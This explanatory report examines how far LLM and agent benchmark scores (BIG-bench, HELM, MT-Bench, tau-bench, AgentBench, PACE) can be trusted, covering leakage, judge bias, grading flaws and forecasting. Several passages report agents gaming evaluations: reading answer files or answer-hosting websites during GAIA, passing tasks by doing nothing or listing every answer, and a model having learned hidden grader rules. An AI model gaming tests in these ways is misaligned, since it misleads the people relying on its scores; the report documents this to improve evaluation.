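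Later models can also reproduce the string. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 among them. This is weaker evidence of a leak than recalling a task, because bloggers and the makers of other benchmarks have copied the string into their own pages. Google filters out text that contains benchmark questions rather than text that contains a canary string, so Gemini could have learned the string without seeing any BIG-bench task. The string can signal a possible leak, but it has not reliably kept marked text out of training data.

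*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage more directly in four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including its options or context and the reference answer. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, even copied a spelling mistake from a programming test.

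The table shows the results for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), for OpenBookQA (science questions) and for GSM8K (school maths problems). The averages cover 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | BBH leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 0.9% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
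| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 2.0% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

Leaked questions are a fairly small problem for BBH. Even if DeepSeek's model had answered every leaked question correctly purely from memory, its BBH score would be less than four points too high. An error of that size matters only when comparing models with very similar scores, but that includes the strongest models, which all score above 90% on BBH.

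ERNIE falls from first place to last when its leaked questions earn no marks. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. If each model would have earned two-thirds of the lost marks without the leaks, ERNIE would still come first, by about 0.2 points. Two-thirds is plausible, since the other three models average nearly 80 on the same benchmarks. The leaks therefore make ERNIE's lead unreliable, but they don't show that it is the worst of the four.

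The test also misses some contamination, because a model may have memorized a question without reproducing it, or may have trained on a reworded copy. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for text with the same meaning as test questions. They found that such duplicates remain widespread and that the usual filters, which look for matching runs of words, miss them.

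HELM Lite uses both OpenBookQA and GSM8K. Stanford no longer adds models to its leaderboards, but a company that runs HELM's software on a new model would have to consider the same problem.

### How far to trust MT-Bench's judge

MT-Bench's questions can leak too, but its scores also depend on GPT-4's judgement. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges covers all pairs of models together, including GPT-4 against the very weak LLaMA-13B. When Zheng and colleagues broke the figure down by pair, it ranged from nearly 100% for models of very different quality to about 70% for closely matched ones, where random votes would give 50%. A company choosing an agent will usually be comparing closely matched models.

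Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges favour the answer shown first. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked each judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75%. They deliberately made the test hard by using pairs of answers that were often about equally good. The usual MT-Bench score avoids this bias because GPT-4 marks each answer on its own, though Zheng and colleagues warned that such marks may shift if the judge model changes.

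Length can also mislead a judge. The team padded the lists in 23 answers with reworded copies of their own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two. GPT-4 also gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but the team had too little data to tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

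A language-model judge can accept wrong answers as correct, which is its most serious fault for forecasting refund decisions. GPT-4 did this in 14 of 20 judgements on maths questions, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to six, and showing it a solution it had produced independently cut them to three. A judge grading refund conversations could make a similar mistake if an agent confidently misstates the refund policy, so the judge should at least have the policy in its prompt.

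Later research still gives reason to doubt language-model judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. One judge, based on OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, wrote its own reference answer before deciding, much as Zheng and colleagues had recommended. It still scored only between 51% and 75%, depending on the type of question. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites experiments in which judges gave higher marks to longer and more polished answers even when they contained factual errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found unstable results in LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use in which a language model both writes the grading criteria and applies them, with some randomness at each step.

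MT-Bench scores can therefore distinguish a good chatbot from a poor one. But when two good models have slightly different scores, the difference is weak evidence of which one people would prefer, and weaker evidence of which one is right more often.

### Two rankings from the same HELM scores

Most of HELM's questions have reference answers, so its results depend less on a judge, but they do depend on how the scenario scores are combined. Gilda and Gilda showed this in July 2026 by ranking the 54 models on the HELM Lite leaderboard twice, once by each model's average score over ten scenarios and once by its score on its weakest scenario. The two rankings correlate strongly (Spearman 0.89), but one model moves 21 places between them, and no model is in the top five of both.

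These results are compatible because the Spearman correlation covers all 54 models, and the top five are a small part of the list. If the models in places 1 to 5 swap with those in places 6 to 10 and nothing else changes, the old and new top fives have no model in common. Ten models have each moved five places, so the squared differences in rank sum to 10 × 25 = 250. This lowers the Spearman correlation by only (6 × 250)/(54 × 2,915), or about 0.01.

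A single model that drops 21 places adds 21² = 441 to the sum of squared rank changes, and the 21 models that each move up one place to fill the gap add 21 more. That lowers the correlation by another 0.02. The two changes together would leave it at about 0.97. The actual correlation was 0.89, about what it would be if every model had moved seven places, so there was a good deal of other movement too.

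Gilda and Gilda argue that an average can hide a dangerous weakness. In their invented example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its average of 0.79 looks respectable, but a shop could not let it answer customers. The argument is sound when failure on one measure makes success on the others useless.

It fits HELM Lite less well, because the scenarios use different scales. Gilda and Gilda single out a weak result of 0.26 on translation, measured by BLEU, which scores how far the wording overlaps with a reference translation. A good translation that uses different words can get a low BLEU score, so 0.26 does not mean that 26% of the translations were right. On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, the top models score 0.96 or more. Taking each strong model's lowest number therefore probably ranks most of them by translation, which a shop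 with customers in one language can ignore. Neither ranking is HELM Lite's official one, which uses win rates and so doesn't require the scenarios to share a scale.

The same comparison on HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tests, gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.87, but four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell to twelfth because it scored 0.28 in advanced maths. The leaderboard with the higher correlation therefore had the less stable top five, so a correlation over the whole list is the wrong figure for a company that only wants one of the best models.

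### AgentBench and the faults of newer agentic tests

AgentBench combines several skills in one score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use it as an example of testing a compound ability, because "agentic capabilities" include understanding what the user wants and producing structured output. They recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries, so that formatting mistakes aren't counted as failures at the task itself. AgentBench's database tasks allow no retries, so their score partly measures formatting. Many of the Mind2Web tasks used in its browsing tests are out of date.

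Audits of several newer agentic benchmarks show what can go wrong when a program has to grade a long series of actions, though they can't show that AgentBench has the same faults.

*tau-bench* is much closer to the refund shop than AgentBench is. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or online shop, follows a written policy and handles requests such as cancellations and returns. The grading relies heavily on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state, which is a problem when the right outcome is no change. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from the benchmark's successor, tau2-bench, and found 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks. A shop's agent may also be right to change nothing, for instance when the policy forbids a refund, but it still has to answer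 the customer.

Faulty grading can greatly inflate scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, compared scores before and after correcting a grading problem. The score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 93.3 to 28.7 on the airline tasks and from 85.3 to 50.9 on the retail tasks.

Other faults lower the scores of good agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a tau2-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The grader fails it because the answer key gives the total as $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights. *J-tau* reports that invalid tasks cap the scores of strong models. Errors that raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones can distort the ranking as well as the success rates.

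*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that more than half of the agentic benchmarks it assessed had implementation flaws, and that the developers of 80% did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design. Its examples include faulty text matching in WebArena, a test of web browsing, and outdated reference solutions in OSWorld, a test of computer use. In tau-bench, an agent could also pass some tasks by listing every possible answer. But a benchmark can avoid the simplest of these problems. In *Veritas*, the do-nothing agent failed all 72 tasks it tried from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and a related science benchmark.

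Agents can also look up the answers during a test, which a model answering a static question from memory can't do. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes this happening on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require browsing the web or reading attached files. The Princeton team found three weaknesses in its own scaffold. The agent could open the folder containing the question files, which also held the correct answers. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. The agent could also visit websites that host copies of the answers, and in many cases it did.

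The scaffold had made some scores too high, so the team removed the answers and the name from the files and blocked the common sites. The team also found faults in the scaffold that had made other scores too low. For example, a missing piece of software had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

A model can also learn the grading rules in training. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges, although the hidden tests check them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A language model counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but Kimi is unlikely to have guessed the vocal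 ranges.

The researchers also ran two models on MaxxBench, for which another team had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. Kimi's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks are harder. Kimi stayed ahead, so the original scores ranked the two models correctly but were poor estimates of their success rates on the changed tasks.

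### How benchmark authors justify their tests

A benchmark could be free of leaks and grading errors and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Twenty-nine experts answered a common set of questions about each paper. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of most papers can't tell whether a small lead could be due to chance.

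Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is still not the same as checking scores against the results of deployed agents.

These percentages are approximate because the answers required judgement. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only papers from six conferences and is based on what their authors reported. A benchmark whose authors never tested its validity might still predict production well, but a company would have no way to know.

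### Repairing the scores

Benchmark makers can fix many of these faults, for example by checking the questions for errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models, inspected each one that any model got wrong, and corrected the answer key or removed the question if they found a fault. Among 600 questions from three BIG-bench tasks, they removed only nine, all from the same task. Some other benchmarks were much worse. A test on reading tables had 27 bad questions in a sample of 200. The method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

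Removing the bad questions from old benchmarks raised the scores, but leading models still failed some easy questions. Developers had tended to blame the last few errors on bad questions. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. This mistake would matter to a shop, since its agent may have to work out whether a customer reported a fault before or after the return period ended.

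Another way to protect against leaks is to hide the test questions. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 test questions from a secret key. Anyone may use a separate set of practice questions, but developers have to ask the benchmark's creators to run the real test. If the questions leak, the creators can use a new key to generate new ones. This protects better than a canary string because it doesn't rely on developers' cooperation. However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors, and outsiders found many of the faults in tau-bench.

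Checks before release can reduce that risk. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two people complete each computer task, and then several leading agents attempt it, to expose gaps in the grading. The team also looks for ways to earn marks without doing the task. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route.

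Agents may still find shortcuts that nobody anticipated, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. When they did this for tau-bench's airline tasks, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. Pass^5 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five tries.

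Logs also show how much harm a failure would have done. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used automated log analysis on the same airline tasks. One agent charged nothing for an extra bag that should have cost $50, and another booked business class for a customer who wanted to stay in economy on the return flight. A pass-or-fail score counts these errors the same as a harmless failure to finish, but a business would care much more about them. However, a language model usually has to read the logs when there are thousands of them, and it can make the same errors of judgement that affect MT-Bench, so a person has to check a sample by hand.

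## Statistical studies: whether benchmark scores forecast scores on other tasks

Leaked questions and wrong answer keys would matter less if all benchmarks largely measured the same thing. Models that do well on exam questions are usually also good at maths and writing code. If the same general ability determines how well a model handles refunds, even a flawed score could rank refund agents in roughly the right order. Researchers have tested part of this argument by checking whether scores on some benchmarks forecast scores on others. Some of the forecasts are surprisingly good, but none of them is a forecast of how a deployed agent performs.

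### A general ability behind many scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on eight static benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions that HELM also uses), GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (short programming problems). They applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised maths and code and a third that mostly reflected programming brought the total to about 97%, so three numbers per model are enough to reconstruct its eight scores quite closely. Ruan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of HELM, in which three factors similarly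 explained 82% of the variation.

Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared people with language models. The first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores, but it explained 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. BBH fits the pattern especially well, as its scores had a 0.96 correlation with those on both MMLU and GSM8K. Krakauer also cites research in which the common factor in human scores strongly predicts job performance, and a company would hope to find a similar link for models.

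Part of the pattern comes from progress over time. Models from 2019 were bad at everything and those from 2025 are good at most things, so scores on different benchmarks would correlate across the whole period even if they didn't among models released at the same time. Krakauer acknowledges that this inflates the correlations. When he analysed four benchmarks within shorter periods, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released after September 2024. The last figure is very uncertain. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

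### Forecasting AgentBench from static scores

Ruan and colleagues went on to forecast scores on benchmarks that they had not used to calculate the components. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the static benchmark scores of many models.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three capability numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃.
3. Using only the weaker models, fit a curve that connects these numbers to scores on the target benchmark.
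4. Calculate the capability numbers of a stronger model from its own static scores, read its target score off the curve, and compare this with the real result.

The curve is E = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where E is the error on the target, from 0 to 1. The weights β and the constant α come from the fit, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The factor h, between 0.8 and 1, allows for marks that even a very weak model gets, and it came out as 1 in most of the experiments. With h = 1, the predicted error is 50% when the sum in brackets is 0, 27% at -1, 12% at -2 and 5% at -3. Over this range, each equal step in ability removes fewer errors than the step before.

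Ruan and colleagues call these curves *observational scaling laws*. An ordinary scaling law describes how performance improves with the computing power, or compute, used to train a model, and finding one usually requires training a series of models. They used public models instead. Within a family, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the capability numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Because the forecast uses benchmark scores rather than compute, it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

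"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used models' scores on static benchmarks, such as exam and programming questions, to predict their AgentBench scores. It held out the top tenth of models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and fitted a curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted the scores of both held-out models, although they did much better than any model used in the fit. Programming and general knowledge had the most weight in the prediction. This is the most direct evidence that static scores can forecast performance on tasks that take many steps. It also suggests that in 2023 AgentBench added little information about a model beyond its scores on exam and programming questions.

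But testing the method on two held-out models can't show how well it ranks strong models against each other, which is what the refund shop wants to know. The forecast also requires GPT-4's static scores, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed.

Ruan and colleagues ran a more demanding test on four BIG-bench tasks where earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly in large models: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Curves fitted to weak models predicted the results of stronger ones, much more accurately than forecasts from training compute. The team published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 further models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The formulas still worked, and the team could not have adjusted them to suit the new results because it had already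 published them.

### PACE: a hundred questions in place of an agent test

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) asked in *PACE* whether 100 cheap questions could predict scores on expensive agentic benchmarks. They estimate that one task from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a real bug in a Python project, costs $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the full set of 500 costs about $600. An MMLU question costs less than a cent.

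The study used 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 19 non-agentic benchmarks totalling about 60,000 questions. HELM, BIG-bench and MT-Bench were not among the 19. The four target benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with images, and SWT-bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug. Every model ran in the same scaffold.

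Song and colleagues scored each question on relevance and importance. Relevance is the strength of the Spearman correlation between the models' results on that question and their results on the target. Importance is how much the question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across all the questions. They chose some questions for relevance alone and others for relevance multiplied by importance. They then used regression to predict a model's target score from its answers to the chosen questions. To keep the fit from depending too much on the particular tasks in the target, they repeatedly drew random samples of those tasks and fitted the regression to all the samples together.

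They tested the method by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn. Each time, they chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13 models, then predicted the score of the one left out. A second regression predicted which of two models would do better.

| Target | Average error (points) | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
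| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

On average, PACE gets about one pair in six wrong. With only 25 questions, its average error was 4.02 points. This makes it useful to a developer deciding which training run to test properly.

Song and colleagues also tried a simpler method, Lasso, and its results show why predictions need to be tested on models left out of the fitting. Lasso chooses questions and fits weights in one step. It ranked the models it had already seen exactly as SWE-bench Verified did, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00, but for models left out the correlation was only 0.15. With 60,000 questions and 13 models, some questions will match any ranking by accident.

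A small average error can also be misleading. Lasso's average error on SWE-bench Verified was 2.82 points, only 0.73 more than PACE's, but its ranking of the 14 models was close to useless. The models must have had similar scores, so small errors could put them in the wrong order.

Predicting a left-out model is also easier than predicting a truly new one, because the data may still include an earlier version of it. Opus 4.5 was still in the data when Claude Opus 4.6 was left out, as were Kimi K2 when Kimi K2.5 was left out and MiniMax M2.1 when M2.5 was left out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error may be larger for a model with a different architecture or kind of training, and they recommend updating the set of models regularly.

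PACE sometimes chooses odd questions. Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web screenshots. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the best models most sharply. PACE also ignores the direction of a correlation when it measures relevance, so a question that good agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right. PACE's success therefore means that static answers contain information about agentic scores, but extracting it requires running a dozen or so models on the target. It doesn't mean that a company can pick the model with the highest static score.

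### APTBench and the effect of comparing similar models

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' published scores on five general benchmarks, including BBH, MMLU and GSM8K, with their scores on four agentic ones: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, and the retail and airline parts of tau2-bench. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, but all three did about equally well at fixing bugs.

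Tau2-bench's retail tasks resemble the refund shop's work, so this result seems to count against relying on BBH, but the comparison has a serious weakness. The general scores come from base models, while the agentic scores come from versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Much of a model's skill with tools may come from that further training. Companies deploy the trained versions, and Ruan and colleagues used trained versions for both the inputs to their forecast and the AgentBench scores they were forecasting. Qin and colleagues also took their results from developers' own reports, so some results were missing and not all came from the same scaffold.

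*Range restriction* may explain another part of the conflict. A correlation falls when the models being compared are more alike, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Ruan and colleagues included very small models as well as large ones, whereas most of the models in the APTBench comparison scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a static benchmark has a correlation of r with an agentic one across all models. The static score then explains a share r² of the variation in agentic scores, and the remaining 1 - r² comes from other causes. Now keep only models whose static scores have u times the original spread, measured by standard deviation. The explained variation shrinks to r²u², but the variation from other causes stays as it was. The new correlation is the square root of the explained share:

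r′ = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9, the static score explains 0.81 of the variance in the other score and leaves 0.19 unexplained. Among models whose static scores have a quarter of the spread, the explained variance falls to 0.81/16, or about 0.05, while the unexplained variance is still 0.19. The static score then explains 0.05/0.24, or 21%, of the variance, so the correlation falls to √0.21, or 0.46.

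| Spread of static scores, compared with all models | Correlation with agentic scores |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the other causes matter as much among strong models as among weak ones. Under those assumptions, a benchmark that ranks models very well across the whole market can be little help to a company choosing among the top few, as HELM Lite's two rankings suggested.

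Range restriction can't fully explain the APTBench comparison, because it shrinks a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative. Chance could explain a single negative correlation, since with twelve models and a true correlation of 0.46, about one sample in fifteen would give a negative result. Chance is less likely to make most of 20 correlations negative, but all 20 come from the same few models, so one unusual group of models could lower many of them at once. The mismatch between base and trained models probably matters too.

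PACE shows that a forecast can work even when the models span a narrow range of ability. Its 14 models were all fairly strong, but Song and colleagues kept the questions on which those models still differed. An MMLU score of 88, by contrast, counts thousands of questions that nearly every strong model answers correctly, which makes the differences between models' scores smaller.

Qin and colleagues built APTBench, a benchmark of 5,982 static questions, from single steps in agents' successful software engineering and web research runs. A model might be given the first part of a run and have to choose the best next step or write the next command. APTBench scores had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified.

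Some of that correlation is unsurprising, because several kinds of APTBench question use bugs from SWE-bench. The web-research questions have no such overlap, and they also correlated strongly. But the APTBench comparison leaves out four models from the general comparison because their base versions were not public. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had the highest MMLU score and a poor result on Terminal-Bench, so it was the sort of model that lowered the general benchmarks' correlations. Qin and colleagues would have had to compute both sets of correlations on the same models to show how much better APTBench is.

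### From one agentic benchmark to another

Agentic benchmarks don't always rank agents in the same order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Exgentic analysis compared rankings across six varied agentic benchmarks and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 put about 83% of pairs of agents in the same order. At 0.32, the figure is about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. A company therefore can't assume that an agentic benchmark will predict how its own agents rank just because the benchmark's agents use tools.

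*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) models success on individual tasks, using results from four agentic coding benchmarks. It assigns an ability to each model and each scaffold, and a difficulty to each task. The chance of success is σ(model + scaffold - difficulty), where σ is the logistic function. With a model ability of 1, a scaffold ability of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1.5, the sum is 0 and the agent has a 50% chance. Moving the same model into a scaffold with an ability of 1.5 raises the chance to 73%. Unlike a HELM or MT-Bench score, this formula can account for two companies getting different results from the same model because their scaffolds differ.

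Ge and colleagues measured the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.93, close to the 0.95 of a version fitted to all the data, including the results being forecast. When they left out a whole benchmark and predicted its results from the other three, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 for the version fitted to all the data.

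Much of that loss probably comes from misjudging how hard the new tasks are, which would affect all agents and need not change their ranking. This error matters more for predicting failures, since a shop would like to know in advance which refund requests its agent will get wrong. Refund requests also differ much more from all four benchmarks than one kind of programming differs from another. The method also can't forecast results for a scaffold that wasn't in its data, which rules out any scaffold the shop wrote itself.

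### A competition with hidden tasks

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in late 2025 in which teams tuned their agents on one set of industrial maintenance tasks and the organisers ranked them on another. The tasks included diagnosing a fault in a chiller and writing a work order. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about kinds of equipment that the public set did not include.

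All teams used the same model, Meta's LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track they could change only the prompts and code that produced a plan, and in the execution track only the code that carried out a given plan. The competition therefore compared scaffolds, so its results cannot show whether HELM or BIG-bench scores for different models would carry over to other tasks. It is closer to the shop improving its refund agent by repeatedly trying it on the same test cases.

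| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman correlation, public to hidden | 0.69 | -0.13 |

In the planning track, the public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden one, but the public scores were about 11 points higher than the hidden scores. Some of that gap would be likely even if the hidden scenarios were no harder, because the organisers kept each team's best result from up to 50 attempts, and a best score usually includes some luck that doesn't repeat.

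In the execution track, the public and hidden rankings had no visible relationship. The public leader's score fell from 72.73% to 45.45% on the hidden test, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the correlation at about -0.64 to 0.45 and call the result only suggestive. The test is too small to support their stronger conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance.

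The small number of scenarios is as much of a problem as the small number of teams. With 11 scenarios, the leader's fall is equivalent to passing five instead of eight, and the two rising teams' gains are equivalent to passing seven instead of five. If an agent succeeds 55% of the time, its score on 11 scenarios will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose that the teams' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 15 points. Two such tests would then correlate at only about 0.5, even if they required exactly the same skills. The teams' true success rates may well have been closer together than that, because the teams shared a model and could change only one part of the code.

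The public planning scores were also too coarse to separate entries. An entry nearly identical to the organisers' starter code and one with a prompt about twelve times as long both reached the top public score of 72.73%. On the hidden scenarios, the entry with the longer prompt scored 63.64% and the starter code 54.55%, a difference of one scenario.

### Ranking agents by how well their results transfer

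*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses the competition to argue for a leaderboard that ranks agents by predictive validity in a narrower sense, the correlation between agents' ranking on a benchmark's tasks and their ranking on other tasks. Patel and colleagues propose three tests. The easiest holds back a random part of the benchmark. The next ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details.

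A correlation between two rankings describes a benchmark and a whole group of agents, so it can't be used to rank one agent above another. For that, Patel and colleagues propose a separate score for each agent:

PV = α × (average score) - β × (variation in the agent's rank across the tests) - γ × (spread of its scores between scenarios)

The weights α, β and γ have not yet been set. With invented weights of 1 for the average score, 0.05 for variation in rank and 0.2 for the spread of scores, an agent that averages 0.80, varies by 4 places and has a spread of 0.5 gets 0.80 - 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.50. A steadier agent that averages 0.74, varies by 1 place and has a spread of 0.4 scores higher, with 0.74 - 0.05 - 0.08 = 0.61. A shop that can't predict next month's customers might sensibly prefer the steadier agent.

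The last term works badly for tasks scored only as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Patel and colleagues measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. If an agent passes 76% of its tasks, both scores are 1 and the spread is 0. If it passes 74%, the lower score is 0 and the spread is 1, so a difference of two percentage points would bring the full penalty.

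They also want leaderboards to report much more than a success rate. They list twelve "tiers" of measurement, drawing on seven earlier benchmarks and systems and on 14 student and research projects that extended AssetOpsBench. Seven tiers cover pass rates, correct tool use, planning quality, separate capabilities, cost, types of failure and reproducibility. The other five concern deployment more directly: infrastructure, multi-turn conversations, when to use extended reasoning, use of outside knowledge, and whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions, checked without relying on an LLM judge. By their count, no existing benchmark covers more than four or five of the twelve, and they argue that HELM's many metrics miss what is specific to agents.

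Results on PHMForge, a benchmark for predicting equipment failures, are another example of how an average can hide a weakness. The success rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, although the tasks had the same format.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested little of this. They write that the existing evidence is "too thin to confirm" their position, that they have not shown the twelve tiers to be independent, and that the 14 projects are unpublished. They also list conditions that would refute them. Under one, their worry is moot unless rankings inside and outside the benchmark correlate at less than 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. But correlations from short tests would often fall below 0.85 through noise alone, as the calculation for 11 scenarios shows. The condition would be fair only with many more scenarios or a correction for chance.

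### Why these correlations can't simply be joined together

They also admit that they have no data linking any of their rankings to results from deployed systems, such as how often human operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises. The other studies lack such data too. Ruan and colleagues forecast scores on AgentBench and BIG-bench, Song and colleagues forecast scores on GAIA and three coding benchmarks, and the competition's forecasts were of scores on hidden scenarios that its own organisers wrote.

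Static scores predict agentic scores, but this doesn't mean they predict production performance, even if agentic scores correlate with it. That inference holds only if both correlations are very high. If static and agentic scores have a correlation of a, and agentic scores and production performance have a correlation of b, the correlation between static scores and production performance can lie anywhere between ab - √((1 - a²)(1 - b²)) and ab + √((1 - a²)(1 - b²)).

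If a is 0.8, about the average that PACE achieved, and the agentic benchmark's correlation with success in production, b, is 0.6, then ab and the square root are both 0.48. The static forecast's correlation with production could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The forecast might predict the part of the agentic score that matters to customers, or only a part that doesn't, such as skill at the benchmark's own format. If a were 0.95 and b were 0.9, the range would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.99, but none of these studies measured b.

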